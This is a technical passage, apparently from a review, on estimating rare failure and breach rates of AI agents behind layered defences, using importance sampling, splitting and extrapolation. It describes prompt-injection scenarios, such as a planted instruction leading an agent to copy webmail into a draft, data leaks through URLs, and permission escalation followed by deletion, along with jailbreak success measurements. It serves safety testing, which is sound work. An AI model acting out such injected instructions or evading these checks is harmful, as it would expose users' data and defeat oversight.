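The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all weights are the same, and it approaches 1 if a single run dominates. Suppose the errors in each token's ratio are independent and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratio is typically about 10% too high or too low. Then 10,000 runs of 100 tokens each are equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted runs. At 500 tokens per run they are equivalent to 67, and at 1,000 tokens to less than one. An agent can easily write tens of thousands of tokens during a task.

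This calculation covers all runs, but the estimate uses only the weights of runs that end in a breach. Those weights can be more even, and a good proposal is designed to make them so. Altering the model for only part of the run also helps. Angell and colleagues let the altered model write the beginning of an answer and the original model finish it. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1, so the length of the rest doesn't affect the weight. For an agent, a tester might alter only the few steps in which the model reads the planted instruction and decides what to do.

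Angell and colleagues also mix the two models' probabilities at every token, so the altered model can produce anything the original can. This doesn't limit the weight of a whole run by much. With equal mixing, each token's ratio is at most 2, but the ratios multiply, so a run of 100 tokens could still have a weight of 2^100. Applying defensive mixing to whole runs sets a much stricter limit. If the tester uses the original model throughout in a tenth of the runs and calculates every weight from the combined distribution, no weight exceeds 10, however long the run is.

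### Finding failure-prone inputs with the cross-entropy method

So far the tester has known which attacks are hard. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a method that learns this from the failures. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. The method changes only how inputs are chosen, so it doesn't require probabilities from the models it tests.

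Their inputs are school-level arithmetic problems made from nine templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions. The researchers tested three models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem. The failures were very concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

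The cross-entropy method uses this pattern to adjust the proposal over ten rounds. It starts by filling every blank at random and collecting the problems that the model gets wrong. For each blank, it calculates how often each value appears among the failures, counting each failure in proportion to its importance weight. It then moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards these frequencies and draws the next round of problems from it. After the last round, the researchers apply defensive mixing and calculate the estimate. The method is designed to minimize a measure of the difference between the proposal and the real distribution of failures, and it is named after that measure.

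For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with majority votes over 16 answers, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than direct sampling to get an equally narrow confidence interval. With votes over four answers, the reduction was only 6%. Voting removes chance errors and leaves those that the same input causes every time, which a proposal can learn to find. On another template, Gemini failed 2.59% of the time, the failures were spread out, and the method needed almost as many runs as direct sampling. An agent doesn't normally take a vote before it acts, so people testing agents should probably expect the smaller reductions.

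Even the smaller figures may be somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues already had a very precise reference value for each failure rate. They repeated each estimate 100 times, kept only the test settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference value at least 98 times, and reported the savings for the most efficient of these settings. A tester who doesn't know the breach rate can't check the intervals this way and has to choose the settings in advance. The failure rates were also less extreme than the paper's title suggests, mostly between 1 in 10,000 and a few percent.

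The method's sampling proportions are also slightly wrong when failures are partly random. It is designed to draw each input in proportion to its real share times its failure probability, *w(a) · p(a)*, which is ideal only if every input always fails or never does. In the running example, it would draw hard attacks 99.9% of the time, and the variance would be exactly as high as with direct sampling. Nearly all of that variance would come from breaches by ordinary attacks, which would carry a weight of 1,251 but occur only about once in a billion runs, so a tester would almost certainly never see one. Drawing 10% of the attacks from the original distribution solves the problem and reduces the variance 56-fold, so defensive mixing is useful even when the proposal covers every kind of failure.

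The approach could carry over to attacks that a tester builds from a list of choices, such as the language, the type of page, the position on the page and the wording. Each attack would go through the complete, unaltered stack, and only the choices would need weights. But the method can't use a round without failures to improve the next one, and if a stack fails once in a million attacks, the first round is unlikely to contain a full breach.

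Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied a version of the cross-entropy method to a model's outputs. After 300 rounds of 128 samples, the proposal made three rare events only 1.4 to 8.8 times as frequent. Two of them still appeared just once in 64,000 samples. Another version, which left out the importance weights while learning, concentrated on the few examples it had sampled and severely underestimated the rates.

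### Estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer

Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and change the model's outputs. They gave five modest-sized open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). When each model gave its single most predictable answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. After 10,000 random samples per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% had produced at least one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

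To estimate these small probabilities more efficiently, the researchers sampled from an altered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often, and reweighted the results. They compared several altered versions on a tenth of the 313 requests, using the same cross-entropy measure, and chose one version per model for the full set. With 1,000 reweighted answers per request, most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues estimated the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. They found similar results for answers that flatter the user or invent facts, with the greatest savings for the rarest behaviors.

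The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, and those are the cases where a better method matters most. Direct sampling is also imprecise when harmful answers are rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Some of the reweighted estimates are far too low for 10,000 samples to check, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 may really be that unlikely to comply, or the proposal may have missed the kinds of harmful answer Phi-4 is most likely to give.

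Each estimate is for one request, so it corresponds to *p(a)* for a single attack, not the overall rate P. Estimates can differ greatly even between requests that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. An estimate of P therefore has to average over many wordings, weighted by how often people use them. Angell and colleagues also extrapolate from their estimates to forecast the worst result among requests they haven't tested.

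The experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the weights for each of the model's turns. The user's turns cancel because a separate, unaltered simulator writes them. The same formula would work for an agent inside a layered defense, with the layers and tools in place of the user, but Angell and colleagues haven't tried this.

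### Searching for a proposal without losing coverage

Yang and colleagues study much rarer events, some occurring only once in a billion outputs. They also alter the model, but they search for the proposal in many small steps. They pay particular attention to under-coverage, their term for when a proposal gives some ways of reaching the event too little probability compared with the original model.

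Under-coverage is hard to detect from samples because the proposal determines which samples the tester sees. The ways of failing that it undersamples would have the largest weights and contribute most to the variance, but they are the least likely to appear. A direct estimate of the unevenness *D* therefore tends to be far too low when the proposal is worst. The search can add to the problem, because if it first finds one way of producing the event, it may keep making that one more likely and the others even harder to discover.

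The researchers respond by measuring how strongly the proposal favors the outputs it produces most, which does show up in samples. They penalize this excess at every token by comparing the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens, not only the sampled one. The penalty applies to every output, including those without the event, so it works even before the first event appears.

The strength of the penalty depends on the effective sample size. It increases when the weights become too uneven, which holds the proposal closer to the original model, and decreases when they are more even than necessary, which lets the event become more common. When the penalty was fixed, a weak one led to severe underestimates because the proposal concentrated on a few outputs, and a strong one left the event too rare.

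The score that guides the search can also cause under-coverage. Yang and colleagues use a score that is separate from the definition of the event, and argue that it should be high for *all* the ways the event can happen, even if it is also high for many harmless outputs. Their example is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A search for more delete commands would waste samples on attempts that lack the permissions, but wouldn't exclude any real case. A score that captured only some of the ways to delete data could make the estimate much too low.

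Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2. Most of the events were a particular token appearing within the next 10 to 50 tokens, chosen because their true rates can be calculated precisely by other means. For one group of events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples brought 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, while direct sampling would need about 92 million. For events in this range, the method used more than 800 times less computing time on average than direct sampling, even counting the time spent finding the proposal.

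These are large reductions in computation for a fairly loose standard of accuracy, but knowing a breach rate to within a factor of ten would still be useful. The method helped much less with events that required several things to happen. When three particular words had to appear in any order, it needed one-eleventh as much computation as direct sampling for an event with a rate of about 4 in a million. For an event with a rate of 8 in 100,000, it needed almost twice as much as direct sampling. A full breach of an agent's defenses also requires several things to happen, over a much longer run.

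None of this guarantees that the proposal covers every way of failing. Yang and colleagues state that the observed weights can look even no matter how uneven the true weights are, because the proposal has never produced the missing cases. The penalty also can't bring back cases that the guiding score ignores.

### Sampling by score, without the model's probabilities

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique from statistical physics that needs only the model's outputs. The tester chooses a score *s* for a finished text and multiplies the text's original probability by e^(λs). The larger λ is, the more often high-scoring texts appear. The weight that corrects for this is

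Z(λ) · e^(−λs),

where Z(λ) is the average of e^(λs) over the model's normal output. The model's own probabilities have canceled, so the tester doesn't need them.

Dorman and colleagues use repeated revision to sample text with these altered probabilities, because no model writes it directly. They cut the current text at a random point, have the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors higher scores. After enough revisions, the texts follow the altered distribution. Revising text this way requires an interface that can continue a partly written answer. The researchers repeat the process for ten values of λ in each direction, gradually increasing its size, and add some direct samples. They express each unknown Z(λ) as an average over all the samples, which gives a set of equations to solve together.

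They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Both methods generated more than 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced about 4 million stories, but few or none in the extremes. The revision method produced examples throughout the range and gave much narrower confidence intervals in the extremes. Some of the unreadable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave them a fairly high probability. A person designing a proposal by hand could easily have overlooked this type of failure.

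The estimates for the extremes are still rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of revisions, some of these estimates changed by almost their full value, so they trust them only to the right order of magnitude. Each text is a revision of the last, so successive texts are similar, and a chain of revisions can stay on one kind of text for a long time without reaching another. When Yang and colleagues compared methods, this one found no examples of three events with rates below 2 in a million, although they had not tuned its settings for each event.

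Readability suits this approach because every text has a score, and a revision can raise or lower that score slightly. A full breach either happens or doesn't. If that is the only score, all the runs that the stack stops score the same, and nothing shows which revisions bring a run closer to a breach. Dorman and colleagues recommend a substitute score that changes gradually and is closely related to the event. For a layered defense, this could be the number of layers that an attack has passed.

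## How does splitting reach a full breach in stages?

With splitting, the tester spends more of the test on runs that have already got partway to a full breach, without changing the attacks, the model or the layers. When a run gets partway, the tester saves it, makes copies, and lets each copy continue separately.

Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for particles passing through a shield. Almost no neutrons get all the way through a thick shield, but a fair share get through the first centimeter, and a fair share of those get through the second. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to explain the arithmetic. A neutron can't reach any depth without passing every shallower one, so its chance of getting through the shield is the product of its chances of getting from each depth to the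 next. Each of these chances is much larger than the product, so it is much easier to measure.

For an agent, a score function takes the place of depth. It measures how close a run has come to a full breach, and each stage begins when a run's score reaches a set level. The stage probabilities multiply as in conditional testing, and copying supplies the extra cases that the later stages need.

### Splitting with fixed levels

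In the simplest version, the tester chooses the levels in advance. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, uses it to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. With *M* runs per stage, it works like this:

1. Start *M* runs from the beginning.
2. Continue each run until it reaches the next level or ends without reaching it. Save the complete state of every run that gets there.
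3. Divide the number of runs that got there by *M*. This estimates the stage's probability.
4. Draw *M* states at random from the saved ones, with repeats allowed, and start a new run from each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last level, which is the full breach, and multiply the stage probabilities.

If the stages were independent, the squared relative error of the result would be approximately

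Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖ · M),

where *pₖ* is the probability of stage *k*. Suppose a full breach takes six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, so the breach rate is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six contributions add up to 0.054, and the square root of that is a relative error of about 23%. This takes 6,000 stage runs, most of which cover only part of a task. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million complete runs for the same precision.

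Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as breaches get rarer. With nine such stages, the breach rate is one in a billion, and 9,000 stage runs give a relative error of 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs to reach the same error.

These figures are ideal because the formula does not account for the history that copies share. After several rounds of copying, many of the runs may descend from the same few originals. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, show a small example in which all 20 final runs came from only two ancestors. A tester can measure the real error by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results. Each repetition needs enough runs of its own, because Jegourel and colleagues warn that with too few, no run gets from one level to the next and there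 is no valid estimate.

### Choosing the levels during the test

The six-stage example assumes that the tester knew where to put the levels. In practice, a level that looks reasonable may turn out to stop 999 runs in 1,000. *Adaptive* splitting avoids this by setting each level from the results so far. Bréhier and colleagues describe the algorithm roughly as follows:

1. Let *n* runs continue to the end, and record the highest score that each one reached.
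2. Set the cutoff so that a chosen number of the worst runs are at or below it.
3. Discard every run at or below the cutoff, and multiply the estimate by the share that remains.
4. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy repeats the survivor's history up to the moment when it first passed the cutoff, then continues with new random choices.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cutoff passes the final level. Then multiply by the share of the remaining runs that are full breaches.

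The most gradual version discards only the single worst run each time. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, gives its squared relative error in the ideal case as approximately

ln(1/P) / n,

and the number of replacement runs as about *n* · ln(1/P). For a breach rate of one in a million, about 400 starting runs lead to roughly 5,600 replacements. The total is again 6,000, but the relative error is 19% instead of 23%. The drawback is that the replacements happen one after another, which is slow. Walter shows that the tester can run many small groups in parallel and combine their counts without losing precision, at least in the ideal case.

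Adaptive splitting also needs more storage, because a discarded run's replacement may start from any point in a surviving run's history. With fixed levels, the tester keeps only the states at the current level. Jegourel and colleagues suggest finding good levels with a quick adaptive test, then fixing those levels in a larger test to get the estimate.

When the adaptive version discards a run, it must also discard every run with the same score, or its estimates can be too low. Bréhier and colleagues tried a faulty variant that discarded a set number of runs regardless of ties. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 in 10 billion, its average estimate was almost 100 times too low. An agent test could easily have many ties. If the score is the number of layers passed, 98.5% of the runs in the running example tie at zero, so a tester who planned to discard the worst tenth has to discard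 all of those runs.

### Stages for a layered defense

The layers are natural stages, but they are often too coarse. In the running example, the stage probabilities are 1.49%, 17.4% and 48.1%, and the first stage accounts for 92% of the squared error in the ideal formula. If the tester could split that stage into two equally difficult ones, each would have a probability of about 12%. A test with 4,000 runs divided equally among the stages would then have an ideal relative error of 14% instead of 23%.

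The tester can define finer stages by the agent's progress towards harm. In the T-shirt example, the tester could give a run one point when the agent opens the page with the planted instruction, and another when its reasoning mentions the instruction. The run could get further points when the agent proposes opening the webmail site, opens it, and copies messages into a draft. Most of these events happen between two layers' decisions.

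López points out that very fine levels make the test more complex and the intermediate results harder to interpret, while very coarse ones risk leaving no runs to continue from. Levels that match recognizable phases of a failure also show where a system is weak. López keeps such levels even when their probabilities differ widely, and continues each stage until both the number of attempts and the number of successes reach set minimums. This rule puts more runs into the hardest stages but introduces a small bias.

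López also restarts the saved states under different countermeasures to see which one best stops the failure from progressing. A developer choosing a third layer could do the same with runs that have already got past the first two. This would compare the options on the cases the new layer would face, though with few saved states the results would mostly reflect a few ancestor runs.

### Saving and restarting an agent

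Splitting requires a system that the tester can stop, copy and restart. This is fairly easy for the language model, because its next output depends on its settings and the text so far, including any hidden reasoning. It is harder for the environment, because a snapshot of a virtual machine can restore files and open programs but can't reverse changes to a live website or recall a sent email. The tester therefore needs an environment that is simulated, or at least sealed off from the outside world.

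The layers may keep state too. For example, Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user after three denials in a row. If a copied run starts with the count of denials reset to zero, the agent gets attempts it wouldn't have in deployment, and the estimated breach rate will probably be too high.

The copies must also be able to turn out differently. If they all use the same random seed, or the model always picks its most likely token, ten copies will do the same thing and provide no more information than one. Copying can still help when the only remaining defense is a fixed rule, but the run has to be copied before the agent proposes its action. After that, the rule will give every copy the same result.

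### When the score misses a route to the breach

Jegourel and colleagues define an ideal score as one that ranks runs by their chance of ending in the event. At a minimum, a run must reach the top level exactly when the event happens. Many scores meet this requirement but are far from ideal. According to *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), finding a good score is a well-known and difficult problem.

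Bréhier and colleagues proved that adaptive splitting is unbiased for any score function and any number of runs, provided the tester handles ties and restarts correctly. But like importance sampling, it can still give estimates that are far too low in most tests, usually because the score function is poor.

The running example has this problem if the score is the number of layers passed. After the first layer, hard and ordinary attacks have the same score, but a hard attack has a 25% chance of getting past the other two layers and an ordinary attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose the layers' verdicts are random, so that copies of one attack can get different results, and the tester uses 200 runs per stage. On average, one hard attack and two ordinary ones get past the first layer. In 37% of tests, no hard attack gets past it, so the later stages contain only copies of ordinary attacks.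 The estimate is then usually zero or a few per million, while the true rate is 1,251 per million.

With 1,000 runs per stage, this happens in less than 1% of tests. But the estimate depends almost entirely on how many hard attacks survive the first stage. The expected number is five, so the relative error is about 45%, rather than the 27% the ideal formula gives.

Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a particle that moves randomly across a landscape with two valleys. An upper and a lower channel connect the valleys, and the particle crosses from one valley to the other before falling back about 1.7 times in a billion. About 70% of the crossings go through the upper channel. The researchers ran adaptive splitting two million times, with 100 copies of the particle in each run.

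When the score was the distance from the starting point, about half of the successful repetitions used only the upper channel and half used only the lower one, and the two groups gave similar estimates. When the score was the horizontal position, 98% used only the lower channel, and their average estimate was 0.55 in a billion, a third of the true rate. Fewer than one in a thousand used only the upper channel, and their average estimate was 2,300 in a billion. For a rarer version of the same event, leaving out the 1,000 largest of six million estimates cut the average by a factor of more than six.

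A tester who does only a few repetitions will probably get similar estimates that are all too low. Specialists call this *apparent bias*. The confidence interval won't reveal this, because the spread also looks small until one of the rare large estimates appears. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, likewise found that the algorithm's statistics matched theory with the ideal score but departed from it with poor scores.

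For an agent, the two channels could be two ways of leaking data. Suppose the score counts steps towards sending an email, but the agent can also leak the data in the address of a web page it opens. Runs on this second route score low until the breach, so the tester keeps discarding them. Bréhier and colleagues recommend using several scores and repeating the test until the resulting confidence intervals overlap. This helps only if at least one score rises as a run progresses along the overlooked route.

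### Redistributing runs without changing the model

Researchers have begun to apply splitting to language models. Three methods from 2026 have been tested on models that answer prompts or hold conversations, but none has been tested on a full agent stack.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method that biophysicists have used since 1996 to simulate proteins. The tester keeps a fixed number of partly written answers, whose weights add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, the model extends every answer by some tokens. The tester then sorts the answers into groups, called bins, that should have similar chances of ending in the rare event. Each occupied bin gets about the same number of continuations, which share the bin's total weight equally. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the answers in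 which the event happened.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look harmless and 10 look dangerous, and each has a weight of 0.001. After redistribution, there are 500 of each kind. Each harmless-looking answer now has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198, and each dangerous-looking one has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. Half of the remaining computation goes to the dangerous-looking answers, but they still make up only 1% of the total weight.

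The method is unbiased however the tester chooses the bins, as long as the choice uses only what has happened so far. To prove this, Liu and colleagues write ψ(x) for the chance that a partial answer *x* ends in the event. They then follow the sum

S = Σ wᵢ · ψ(xᵢ),

where *wᵢ* is the weight of answer *i*. At the start, every answer is empty, so *S* equals the true probability. Extending the answers doesn't change *S* on average, because the current chance of the event is already an average over all possible continuations. Redistribution doesn't change it on average either. If a bin has a total weight *W* and gets *m* continuations, each one has a weight of *W/m* and is a copy of answer *i* with probability *wᵢ/W*. The bin's expected contribution to *S* is therefore

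m · (W/m) · Σ (wᵢ/W) · ψ(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ · ψ(xᵢ),

the same as before. At the end, ψ is 1 for answers in which the event happened and 0 for the others, so *S* is the estimate itself.

Redistribution within a bin increases the estimate's variance by *W²/m* times the variance of ψ among the bin's answers, so a good bin contains answers with similar values of ψ. A toxicity score doesn't distinguish well between stories that are only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues group early partial answers by the model's internal representations and switch to the score later.

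The measured gains were small. In the main experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000 for one opening. The best version of Weighted Ensemble sampling was as precise as direct sampling would be with 2.16 times as many samples. This ratio was 2.02 and 1.01 for two other versions that used internal representations. It was 0.38 with the toxicity score alone, which is worse than direct sampling. With random bins, 91% of the estimates were zero.

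With the 14,336 samples used in each test, direct sampling would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. The best version gave an estimate of zero only 2.9% of the time. But its estimates had a standard deviation of about 160% of the true rate, so a single test could still be far off. The gain of 2.16 is also uncertain, because the estimates vary so much and there were only 40 repetitions.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per test. For a request about disinformation, the model gave a harmful answer 2.6% of the time, and the estimates varied by about 0.5 percentage points, the same as direct sampling would with as many samples. For a request about illegal goods, the rate was 0.25% and the estimates varied less than half as much as direct sampling would, though this rests on only five repetitions. The method seems to help more when the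 event is rarer, as expected.

Splitting has an advantage over importance sampling when the definition of a failure changes. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the test, so that about 6.6 times as many stories counted as toxic. When they reused the old samples, two methods that sample from an altered distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because that distribution favored the original kind of toxic story. Most versions of Weighted Ensemble sampling, a splitting method, were within about 2%. This could be useful for agents, since testers often revise what counts as a breach after reading the results.

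Unless a model is open, its internal representations are usually available only to its developer. Outsiders working with a closed model would have to rely on a score or on a separate model that groups similar texts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies adaptive splitting directly to a model's internal activations.

### Varying the attack instead of copying the run

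Copying a run doesn't help if everything after the attack is deterministic. A filter that always gives the same text the same danger score will block every copy of an attack it has blocked once. The tester can still split the problem into stages by changing the attack. Engineers have used this method, called *subset simulation*, since 2001 to estimate how often structures fail.

The tester draws, say, 1,000 attacks, scores them, and keeps the best 100. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce new attacks, accepting a change only if the attack still scores above the cutoff. When there are 1,000 attacks again, the tester raises the cutoff and repeats. For an agent's input filter, the score could be how close the filter comes to letting the attack through. A filter that blocks everything above a danger score of 0.5 could have stages at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on.

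The changes must preserve the attack distribution. If the tester builds attacks from independent choices, such as language, type of page and wording, redrawing one choice at random from its usual distribution and keeping the new attack only if it meets the cutoff is enough. Asking a language model to "improve" the attack would turn the test into a search, and the result would no longer estimate the breach rate.

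Attacks that differ by small changes also provide less information than independent ones. A formula that Walter quotes accounts for this by multiplying the squared relative error by 1 + γ, where γ measures how similar the attacks are. If γ is 3, the relative error in the six-stage example doubles from 23% to 46%.

Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation to language models with a system called RARETRAP, published in September 2026. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works with commercial models. The system draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. This gives every possible prompt an exact probability, but the prompts are not a sample of what users write. Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how common a behavior is in deployment.

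The researchers tested 12 models for excessively long answers, usually at least 20,000 tokens, and ten of them for extreme repetition as well. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the behavior, they reported that share without any splitting. The abstract's probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations come from these cases. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, and the others took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, 3,700 evaluations gave a rate of about 3.4 in 10,000 for answers of at least 20,000 tokens.

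The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. One Nemotron model wrote excessively long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling for four combinations of model and behavior. In each case, the average of five repetitions fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in these comparisons. They also note that tied scores, such as those for answers of equal length, can bias the estimates, and that their system doesn't correct for this.

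The tests of Claude came closest to a layered defense, because the provider's safety filter screened prompts before they reached the model. The filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, but only about 30% by the fourth stage. The later stages had concentrated on prompts that got past the filter, even though the score measured only the length of the answer. Testing a full stack of defenses this way would require the same effect across several layers and many actions.

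### Learning the score from a judge model

If nobody can write a good score function by hand, a program might learn one from examples. Wang and colleagues do this in SCARCE, a version of subset simulation from June 2026. They give conversations to Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and record its internal activations. SCARCE reduces these to a single number that separates safe answers from successful jailbreaks, and uses levels of this number as its stages.

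Because the number doesn't match the judge's verdict exactly, the method first estimates how often it exceeds a threshold and then corrects the result. The correction uses the threshold's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are real jailbreaks, and its recall, which is the share of real jailbreaks that it flags:

P(jailbreak) = P(flagged) · precision / recall.

If the threshold flags 2% of answers with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the corrected rate is 1.6%. The correction depends on the style of attack. When Wang and colleagues switched from PAIR to attacks in the style of GCG, an automated method that optimizes an attack's text, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Recalculating it from labeled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. The error also depended on the score used. A score that had worked well on images of handwritten digits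 had an average error of 56.6% on jailbreaks, compared with 2.6% for the best score.

That 2.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% on average. The jailbreaks in this experiment also weren't rare, since PAIR succeeds often. The overall rate is low only because Wang and colleagues multiply PAIR's success rate by the small fraction of users who are hostile. A tester could count PAIR's successes directly and do the same multiplication, which is how the researchers calculated their reference rates. They acknowledge that the fraction is a scaling factor and not a model of how hostile users behave.

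SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the tester stops early. If the estimate for each stage isn't too high on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the overall estimate never exceeds the true rate by more than a factor of 1/δ. For δ = 5%, this means at least a 95% chance that the estimate is never more than 20 times the true rate. SCARCE has no corresponding limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, and underestimating is the more dangerous error for someone relying on the defense.

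## Can the breach rate be extrapolated from more frequent failures?

Unlike importance sampling and splitting, extrapolation can be used even if no full breaches happen during the test. The tester measures a more frequent kind of failure, sees how its rate changes with some condition, and assumes that the trend continues to the condition of interest. This can take far fewer runs. It also avoids causing many severe failures on purpose, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out can be dangerous even in a test. The drawback is that the tester never observes the rate at the condition of interest. More runs make the measured rates more precise, but they don't test whether the trend continues.

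The changing condition can be the number of queries, the model inside the agent, or the number of layers around it.

### From hundreds of queries to a whole deployment

A query that fails to produce harmful output on one attempt may succeed on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. For an attack on an agent, this is *p(a)*. It varies between queries even when none succeeds in the test, so it provides information that a count of successes doesn't.

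The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries from a much smaller test of *m* queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*.
2. Rank the scores. Estimate the share of all queries that exceed the *i*-th highest score as S = i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
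4. Set S to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast shrinks it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. One query in 100,000 is therefore forecast to have an elicitation probability above 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

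The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. The tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, is straight on this scale. The theory alone doesn't determine which type applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, then tested whether it worked.

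The breach rate, P, is an average over all attacks, not the failure probability of the worst query. But the same fitted tail can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries runs once. Averaged over the possible sets of queries, that chance is 1 − (1 − P)^n, so a forecast of it also gives a forecast of P.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence that contained the dangerous information. They compared their method with a simpler one, which they call log-normal, that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

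| What they forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Gumbel forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell with larger tests, to about 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test queries. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

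A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much higher, which limits how large the error can be. Using the highest value in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

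The extrapolation assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. The deployments in the experiments were also at most about a thousand times as large as the tests.

### Better estimates for each query

A fixed sentence is a poor substitute for all the ways a model can give a harmful answer. Repeated sampling is more realistic, but it takes a lot of compute and gives a score of minus infinity to any query that never succeeds. Angell and colleagues instead use the importance-sampling estimates described earlier.

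They tried this on their reworded harmful requests, using a random 30% of the 7,725 to predict results for the other 70%. If *F* is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

For example, if one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it. The predictions agreed well with results on the held-out queries.

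This test was fairly easy because each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost certainly put some rewordings of every request in the test set. The formula also uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so for any τ above the highest estimate in the test, *F* is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many queries arrive. Forecasting anything worse than what the test contained would require combining the better estimates with a fitted tail, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

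### When the tail doesn't continue

Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to billions of queries, because that is only a little further along a logarithmic plot. But different curves can look the same over the measured range and diverge beyond it.

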